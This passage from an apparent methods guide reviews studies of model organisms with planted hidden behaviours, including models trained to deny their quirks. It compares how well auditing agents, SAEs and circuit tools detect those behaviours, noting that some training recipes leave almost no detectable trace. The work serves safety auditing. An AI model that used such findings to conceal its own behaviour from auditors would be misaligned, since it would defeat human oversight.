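As a remedy, they propose mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. They held the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added increasing amounts of web text. Even one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level for naming the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model, so some of the traces may have faded because there was less planted behaviour to find. They also tested mixing only for fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

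Narrow fine-tuning can have other side effects on model organisms. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted incompatible answers. One organism, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on data that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. A researcher who found a "persona" direction in that model might well have found a direction for Hitler as a topic. Mixing in harmless data restored consistency in two politically slanted organisms, but Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

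### AuditBench: the same behaviours, four recipes

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in separate models, using demonstrations in one and synthetic documents in the other. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained two versions of each not to confess, one on examples of good answers alone and one with KTO, which also uses examples of bad answers. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

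An AI agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest recipe (documents, with good answers alone) and 22.2% on the hardest (demonstrations, with KTO).

The recipe also affected whether interpretability tools helped. On the easiest recipe, the five tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9% on average. On the recipe that used demonstrations instead of documents, they made almost no difference. On the KTO models, they lowered the agent's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. A researcher who tested only one of these recipes could have concluded that such tools help, do nothing or hurt, depending on the recipe.

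Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed its behaviour but didn't equalize that strength across models, so some models may have been easier to audit simply because they showed their behaviour more often.

### Matching the behaviour first

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used models with three harmless quirks. One model treats eight false claims about baking as true, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F. Another favours Italian food, and a third brings up submarines in any military context.

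They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these fine-tune a finished model on preference pairs, demonstrations or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, reruns the preference stage of the model's original training with under 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs changed or added to teach the quirk. It is meant to imitate how a model might acquire a habit by accident.

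Combining three quirks, seven methods and two base models (OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) gives 42 model organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders, and five repeat OLMo submarine models with newly generated data, bringing the total to 61.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The teachers were the organisms and models given the quirk only as an instruction in the prompt. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. After exclusions, 87 students remained in the analysis.

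To match behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues defined the quirk expression rate as the share of answers that show the quirk on prompts that should trigger it. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the seven versions of each quirk had similar rates on one set of prompts, then measured the rates again on 435 new ones. The rates were about 30% for cake, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines, and nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The quirks rarely appeared on 1,000 unrelated prompts. In another check, an AI investigator generally couldn't guess a model's quirk from ordinary answers, but it often could for the submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main comparison.

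The four main tools were the logit lens, activation steering, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. The Jacobian lens is a logit lens that corrects for changes in how layers store information. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The main results came from applying all four to the difference between an organism and an earlier version of the model.

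### Equal behaviour, very different scores

The OLMo submarine models show how large the differences can be. The logit-lens score here is the total probability of submarine-related words among the top 100, averaged over text positions, at the best of three layers.

| How the team planted the quirk | Answers with submarines | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% |
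| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The scores differ twentyfold, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score, so the strength of the behaviour can't explain this ranking.

It would be convenient if the ranking were the same for every quirk, because benchmark builders could then pick the hardest method and use only that. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, applied the method of Minder and colleagues to 19 of the OLMo organisms and counted how many of the words it produced were relevant to the fine-tuning:

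| How the team planted the quirk | Cake | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Documents, mixed | 25.2% | 0.3% | not tested |
| Documents, unmixed | 22.5% | 4.6% | not tested |

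For the cake facts, training on documents left by far the clearest traces. For Italian food, unmixed preference pairs and unmixed documents left about equally clear traces. For submarines, only unmixed demonstrations left much of a trace. A team that tested its tool on a model trained on cake documents would conclude that traces of fine-tuning are easy to read, while a team that used cake demonstrations would find nothing.

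Rankings also changed with the base model. The methods ranked in much the same order on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, as measured by activation oracles and steering, but in quite different orders for cake. When Szablewski and colleagues generated new preference data for the submarine quirk instead of adapting existing datasets, the quirk was harder to detect with the logit lens and steering at a similar expression rate.

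The most consistent result was that integrated DPO scored lowest or nearly lowest on activation oracles and steering for every quirk and both base models. The logit lens results for Italian food did not follow this pattern, though many of those scores were too low to distinguish from noise.

Data order had little effect. The three versions of each cake model had similar scores, and the few exceptions differed much less than the scores of models trained with different methods.

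### Why are the students harder to read?

Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time for students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% for the organisms themselves. The students' average was lower for every quirk and both base models. Their rate still varied with how the teacher was trained, from 5.6% for DPO teachers to 21.7% for document-trained teachers and 28.9% for teachers trained on demonstrations.

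Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which makes model organisms easy to spot. A student model is trained only on the teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise normal text.

The students of prompted teachers also learned from a model's own answers, and activation oracles often identified their quirks, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. But those students are poor evidence either way, because the quirk appeared in as many as 12.5% of prompted teachers' answers to unrelated prompts, and some of the students were easy to identify from ordinary output.

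Distillation takes little compute to produce a hard test. Ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on one high-end GPU, while integrated DPO took about four hours on four. But a model that is harder to interpret isn't necessarily more realistic. Integrated DPO resembles a way that habits could arise in practice, whereas nobody has shown that naturally acquired behaviours look like those of distilled students.

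### Does mixing in unrelated data help?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested this on eight pairs of OLMo organisms with matched behaviour. Mixing substantially lowered the activation oracles' score in two pairs, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues used one unrelated example for each quirk example, ten times the proportion that made a clear difference in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

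Mixing looks better in the table of relevant words above. The unmixed model left noticeable traces in four cases, and mixing removed nearly all of them in three. The exception is the cake documents, even though Minder and colleagues found that mixing worked on organisms taught false cake facts through documents. Both groups mixed in web text from the same collection, but they used different base models and very different amounts of data. Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents throughout, whereas the mixed OLMo cake model saw about 720. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Weaker belief in the false facts may also explain part of Minder and colleagues' success.

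So whether mixing helps seems to depend on the tool, the quirk and the type of training data, which makes it far from a dependable remedy. But Szablewski and colleagues did not refute the earlier result, because they used other tools and covered preference pairs and demonstrations, which the original mixing test did not.

Wang and colleagues go further and advise against mixing in chat data by default. They trained Llama models to show demographic biases in medical questions, and those models had almost no activation traces to remove. Mixing only made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, in all six comparisons. Their advice is good for models like these, but when a model does leave clear traces, it makes sense to train it both with and without chat data and compare the results.

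### What the matched comparison leaves open

Matching the behaviour meant giving up on matching the training. Szablewski and colleagues had to tune learning rate and data volume separately for each organism, so "preference pairs" or "mixed" is a label for a bundle of choices. The pair of Italian-food models trained on preference pairs is the worst case:

| | Mixed | Unmixed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples seen | 256, half of them unrelated | 2,560 |
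| Learning rate | 0.000025 | 0.0000025 |
| Batch size | 16 | 128 |

If these two models differ internally, mixing is only one of several possible causes. Six of the eight OLMo pairs did share a learning rate, which makes them fairer tests, though the amount of quirk data usually still differed. The unrelated data for preference pairs and demonstrations came from a dataset that Szablewski and colleagues later found to contain about 36% duplicates.

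A benchmark with a single recipe is still flawed, because its users would be relying on one such bundle, and the study shows that bundles differ. But the study doesn't prove that DPO itself, for example, hides behaviours better than demonstrations do.

The models are also less closely matched than they seem when the behaviour is rare. The Italian-food models recommended Italian food in 9.2% to 14.5% of answers, but OLMo already did so in 3.0% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore added 6.2 points in one model and 11.5 in another, nearly twice as much. The submarine comparison doesn't have this problem, because its rates are high and differ in the wrong direction to explain the scores.

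Models with the same expression rate can differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues scored the organisms' chat answers with MT-Bench, a test in which an AI judge grades answers out of ten. The cake model scored 3.85 when trained on mixed demonstrations and 5.14 when trained on unmixed ones, compared with 5.34 for the original model. In one example, a damaged model kept repeating itself in an ordinary conversation.

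They then checked whether such damage affects the tools. When the logit lens was applied without an earlier model for comparison, it did better on organisms with more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76 over 19 models). Most of that correlation comes from the difference between DPO models, which kept more of their abilities, and the rest. With an earlier model for comparison, as in the main results, the correlation was only 0.16 and could easily be chance, so lost ability probably doesn't explain the large spreads in those logit-lens scores.

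The planted behaviour can itself be a confounder. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues examined 80 organisms with hidden rules for deciding whether to buy a car. Tools recovered the rule more often from the more capable organisms because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to general ability when trained in. An AI agent that saw only ten of an organism's yes-or-no answers, and used no tools, had the same pattern of success, even though the organism's general ability could not have helped it. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing training methods within one quirk, but it remains when scores are compared between quirks. The fact that submarines were easier to find than cake facts is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a higher expression rate.

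The check on data order is weaker than the rest of the study. It used only the cake quirk, which most tools could barely detect in any version, so nearly all the scores were close to zero and had little room to change. Repeating the check with the submarine models would be much more informative, because their scores are high enough to move in both directions. Until someone does, small differences between single submarine or Italian-food models could be accidents of one training run, though a twentyfold difference probably isn't.

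All the models in the matched study have about a billion parameters, and their quirks are harmless. AuditBench's results also varied greatly with the training recipe, and its models are seventy times larger, with behaviours closer to what auditors worry about. But AuditBench doesn't control for behaviour. An experiment that did so with models of that size would do much to settle whether the recipe itself causes the variation.

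### What a score from one recipe is worth

Testing a tool on model organisms made with one fine-tuning recipe can show that it finds behaviours planted that way, which may be all that a first paper on a new method needs. But the test doesn't measure the tool's success rate on other models, and the strength of the evidence from an audit that finds nothing depends heavily on that rate.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that found 90% of planted behaviours in one set of test models and never raises a false alarm. If that 90% rate holds for this model and the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the rate is instead 16%, as it was for activation oracles on distilled students, the chance falls only to about 8.5%, and an auditor who assumed 90% would feel reassured after learning almost nothing.

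A team that wants to rely on a tool's score should therefore plant each behaviour in several ways and on more than one base model. The set should include models trained on preference pairs and students distilled from DPO-trained teachers, which were often hard to read, as well as models trained on demonstrations and documents, which most existing results come from. The team should aim for similar expression rates and look at the score for each recipe, since an average would hide failures. If auditors won't have an earlier version of the model they are checking, the team should withhold it in tests too, because the strongest results of Szablewski and colleagues depended on having one.

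No set of test models can guarantee how a tool will perform on behaviour that nobody planted, because nobody knows which training recipe comes closest to how such behaviour arises. Consistent scores across very different recipes give some reason to trust the tool on a new model. If the score drops sharply when the team fine-tunes on demonstrations instead of documents, the team has no good reason to expect better on a model whose training it never saw.

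## Separate differences between models from noise in the tool

Interpretability tools can give different results on the same model. Suppose a team searches for the sorting circuit in two transformers, one trained with weight decay and one without, and the two circuits share only half their connections. Weight decay could explain the difference, but so could noise in the tool. To check, the team searches the first transformer again with a fresh sample of lists. If the new circuit also shares only half its connections with the old one, the comparison gives no evidence that the models differ.

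Running the tool several times on one fixed model, before comparing models, shows how much its output varies by itself. Many tools give identical output when rerun with the same inputs and settings, so each run has to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the sample of prompts or the tool's own seed. Suppose the average distance between outputs is 0.25 for runs on one model, 0.30 for refits and 0.45 for different recipes. Most of the apparent seed variation comes from the tool. Subtracting the distance between refits from the distance between recipes already removes tool noise on average, because the tool is equally noisy on each refit. But a team that skips this check may still mistake tool noise for seed variation, and enough noise can hide a real effect of the recipe.

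### How edge attribution scores a connection

Edge attribution is a common way to find circuits. Its exact form is activation patching applied to one connection at a time. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces the connection's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, and records how much the output changes, such as how much the difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's score shrinks.

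If $Y$ is the output measure, $x$ the normal prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $M_e$ the value that connection $e$ carries, the score is

$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so scoring each one on 100 prompts, with two runs per prompt, would take about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each connection's score by multiplying the change in its value by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output responds to that value.

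This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the output equals the connection's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. The value is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the true effect of the replacement is −1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives a score of zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two values. The average here is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct score of −1.

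The tool then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts and uses a selection rule to decide which connections belong in the circuit.

### How far repeated circuits overlap

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the noise in this process, starting with exact scores in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. This variation comes from the model, which relies on a connection more for some prompts than for others. With EAP, which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise.

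They then repeated the whole search on three tasks: choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. One test resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets (bootstrapping), and another used newly generated prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits by intersection over union (also called the Jaccard index), as Bau and colleagues did for image regions. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

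| Model and task | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, new prompts | Error, resampled prompts | Error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

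Across all models and tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 with resampled prompts, 0.79 with new ones and 0.80 with reworded ones. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. The table gives a reason to doubt this, since resampling one dataset shouldn't normally cause more variation than collecting new datasets of the same size and kind. For Llama on the names task, the error also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with new prompts, so the two sets of prompts probably differed in other ways.

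The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on verbs is weak evidence of stability, because that circuit had only one connection. Several of the Llama circuits barely explained the model's behaviour, so they are poor evidence of how stable a good explanation would be. The years task provides better evidence, because the Llama circuits there agreed with the full model on about 79% of prompts. Their average overlap under resampling was still only 0.42.

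The tool's settings mattered as well. On the years task, six of the seven settings tried on an instruction-tuned Llama gave circuits with errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but the most typical circuit's overlap with the others ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. A team that used one setting for its first model and another for its second could easily find two nearly separate circuits even if the models did not differ.

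The type of corruption is also a setting. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token representations in GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. But a connection may matter for large disturbances and not for small ones, so changing the noise level doesn't test only the tool.

The searches did consistently exclude most connections. Across 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared. Seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

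They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. In their own resampling test, only the one-connection circuit passed. Any report of an overlap score should therefore include the circuit's size.

When there are few candidates, a team can avoid search noise by testing every combination. In the comparison of GPT-2 models described earlier, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, so the differences they found between models can't come from a search that stopped at different subsets. They also showed that the number of interventions needed to confirm a circuit's size grows with the inverse square of the gap between its success rate and the threshold. At a 90% threshold, confirming a pair of heads that succeeds 90.5% of the time takes roughly 100 times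 as many interventions as confirming one that succeeds 95% of the time.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Better scores would not always lead to a single circuit. Suppose a network has two copies of a detector, and either one is enough. A search that removes unneeded parts one at a time will remove whichever copy it tests first, and then the other becomes essential. Searches that test the copies in a different order will therefore find different circuits, and both circuits will work.

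*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if its performance is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the full model's. It defines a model's circuits as non-unique if two different circuits are both faithful, and as strongly non-unique if those two also overlap very little.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect different computations. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The copying rule was the same in every condition.

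For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC, a tool that removes a connection if corrupting it barely changes the model's output. This gave 75 circuits. The average overlaps were:

| Pythia model | Same frequency band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 |
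| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The middle column shows that repeating the search within one band gives almost the same overlap as comparing circuits from different bands. The difference between the two overlaps is statistically reliable in every model, but it is never larger than 0.032. A researcher who ran the tool only once per band on the largest model would have seen just the overlap between bands, about 0.37, and might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

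Circuits were on average only 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands' prompts than on their own. Connections that appeared in just one condition were also useful across bands. In the largest model, adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point.

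These averages don't show a substantial difference in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the rarer words produced larger circuits that included most of what the others used. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. This fits their explanation, but it also means a small circuit can't always replace a larger one.

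In another test, which didn't depend on ACDC, they copied the full model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorized answer. The first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six models. In those models, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on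 the other. The method can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, though it might miss subtler ones in a large language model.

A lenient test can make different circuits seem interchangeable. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the tool removed. With that method, the set of connections common to all five conditions was 51% to 99% accurate, depending on the model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, accuracy was 12% to 62%.

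They recommend running at least three searches per condition, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. This takes a lot of compute, since their 75 circuits required about 736 GPU-hours.

Variation between searches can also reflect real differences in mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that one task can involve several mechanisms, and that averaging scores over all the prompts mixes them into one circuit. When it grouped prompts before searching for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, some of the resulting circuits worked only on their own variant of the task. If a dataset mixes two such variants, resampling changes their proportions, which can shift the circuit because the mix of mechanisms has changed. A team that gets unstable circuits should check whether the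 circuits fall into groups, and whether each group's circuit works on the other's prompts.

### Training choices and the number of valid circuits

Some networks may allow more valid circuits than others. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 study, trained small networks on Boolean tasks, which combine true and false inputs by logical rules. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Two methods meant to encourage sparsity, L1 regularization (which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and pushes many to zero) and orthogonalization, correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but with increasingly redundant circuits.

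These networks are tiny, so the results may not carry over to language models, but they are a good reason to repeat the search on every model in a comparison. If a team compares a narrow network with a wide one, the wide one's circuits may vary more between searches because it contains more circuits that work. Noise measured on the narrow network would then be too low a baseline for the wide one. The weak result for L1 suggests that a team shouldn't count on a sparsity penalty to produce a single correct circuit.

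### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

An SAE's features vary with its own seed. To measure how much, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only that seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

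By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each were missing from the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, so a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

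The SAE's own settings affected the overlap. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs that used ReLU and an L1 penalty on activations were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. A team comparing two models should therefore match these settings.

A shared seed can also make SAEs look more similar than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

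Low feature overlap can exaggerate the disagreement between SAEs, because two sets of features can describe the same space with different axes. In three dimensions, take the usual axes and the rotated set

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$$

The highest cosine similarity between an old axis and a new one is 2/3. With a threshold of 0.7, the two sets share no features, yet both span the whole space.

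Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. The individual features in this group differed between SAEs but covered much the same region of activation space. They also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features did.

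So a missing stable feature is much better evidence of a difference between models than a missing unstable one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. This doesn't contradict the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, because the 75% comes from comparing only decoder vectors, with a smaller dictionary and a different model.

### Does regularizing the SAE help?

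In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty to the SAE's own weights, which is separate from the model's weight decay covered earlier. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on one layer of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. With the penalty, the share of live features that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

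The penalty also left about 90% of the features dead. With 40 features active at a time, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Reproducible features went from under 2% of the live features, or at most about 330, to 35%, or about 600. Their number therefore seems to have risen, but by a much smaller factor than their percentage.

Steering success rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. However, Jedryszek and Crook could steer only with features that had a valid automatic explanation. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If steering had failed for the other 115, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0%.

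They suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they didn't compare the regularized SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 features. Since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs, that comparison is needed before the benefit can be credited to the penalty itself. For now, the penalty is worth trying for getting more repeatable features, but a team should check that it hasn't removed the features the study is about.

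### Use an untrained network as a control

A stable result may not depend on what the model learned. To check this, a team can run the tool on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the finding appears there too, it doesn't depend on training, so it can't be evidence about the training recipe.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One kind of random network used Pythia's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

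To score the features, one language model explained when each feature activates, and a language model then used the explanation to pick out tokens that activate it. The scores for trained and random networks were often very similar, especially in the largest model, though the gap was clearer in smaller models. Earlier work had found that these scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well.

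This can happen because a random network still responds consistently to each token. A feature that activates only on the word "the" is easy to explain, and an untrained network can produce one.

The measure that separated the networks best was how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

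$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

However, high entropy alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding. Entropy was still high, but the explanations worked about as well as chance. Entropy is therefore informative only when the explanation score is well above chance.

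SAEs can also score well when parts of the SAE, rather than the model, are randomized. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did almost as well at probing (0.69 against 0.72) and about as well at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

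In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them.

In a comparison of training recipes, the random networks should match each trained model's weight sizes. Heap and colleagues found that random networks matched to trained ones resembled them more closely than networks at initialization did. Weight decay changes weight sizes, so two recipes may need different controls. If a difference between two trained models also appears between their matched random versions, weight size alone may explain it.

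## Design the comparison and report it

Suppose the team with the ten sorting transformers wants to claim that small transformers in general learn the two-part circuit it found. Its ten networks share one recipe, so it has to train new ones, and it has enough compute to train about forty. How much the team learns from the new networks depends on how it divides them among recipes and seeds.

### Choose the factors and cross them

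Forty networks are enough to vary two or three training settings. The best settings to vary are those that differ among the networks the claim covers and could plausibly change the measurement. Weight decay meets both conditions, and its strength differed two-hundredfold even between two studies of modular addition. Settings that nearly everyone leaves at the same value are a lower priority. The values tested for each setting should be far apart, but all of them should produce networks that can sort. The team can check this by first training one network at each value.

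The team should then train networks with every combination of levels (a crossed design). Changing one factor at a time takes fewer networks but can miss an effect that appears only when two settings change together. In the invented results below, the score is the share of a network's accuracy that remains when the team ablates everything except the two-part circuit.

| Optimizer | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
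|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Muon | 0.79 | 0.52 |

A team that started from AdamW with a decay of 0.01 and changed one factor at a time would see drops of 0.02 and 0.01, and would conclude that neither factor matters. It would never train the fourth combination, where the score is 0.25 lower than adding the two drops would give.

In real experiments, an effect can even change direction. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated data into the training data of distilled students. The accuracy of activation oracles fell by an average of 17.4 percentage points for students whose teachers had learned from demonstrations, rose by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers, and barely changed for students of teachers trained on preference pairs. Researchers who used only one kind of teacher would have found only one of these results and could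 easily have mistaken it for the general effect of mixing.

The tool's settings can interact with the training recipe too. In the same study, activation oracles gave all the Italian-food organisms about the same score when they worked from an organism's own activations, but the scores varied widely when they worked from the difference between the organism and an earlier model. How much the recipe appears to matter for this quirk therefore depends on the tool setting. Trying a second setting requires no new training, so the team can try it on every network.

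Three factors with two levels each make eight recipes, and five seeds per recipe use up the forty networks. If that is too many networks to train, the team can train four of the eight recipes, chosen so that every pair of levels from two different factors occurs exactly once. But then each factor's effect can't be separated from the interaction between the other two. This half-sized design is good for identifying which factors need a full comparison, but it's a poor basis for a final claim.

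The team can't always change one factor at a time. For example, Muon and AdamW usually need different learning rates, so a shared one could handicap either optimizer. The team can tune the learning rate for each with the same number of trials, and then describe the factor as "optimizer with its tuned learning rate".

### Compare variation between and within recipes

Here is a second invented example, with three recipes and five seeds for each:

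| Recipe | Scores of the five networks | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 |

Within each recipe, the scores differ from the mean by −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the estimated variance between seeds is

$$s^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0001 + 0.0004}{4} = 0.00025$$

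The three means have a variance of 0.01. A small part of this comes from the seeds, because a mean of five networks still contains a fifth of the seed variance. Subtracting that part gives the variance due to the recipes:

$$s^2_{\text{recipe}} = 0.01 - \frac{0.00025}{5} = 0.00995$$

The recipes therefore account for $0.00995/(0.00995 + 0.00025)$, or about 98%, of the estimated variance.

A team that had trained with only recipe A would report a mean of 0.80 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.00025/5}$, or about 0.007, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.82. That is a good estimate for recipe A, but the team would not know that the interval excludes the means of both other recipes.

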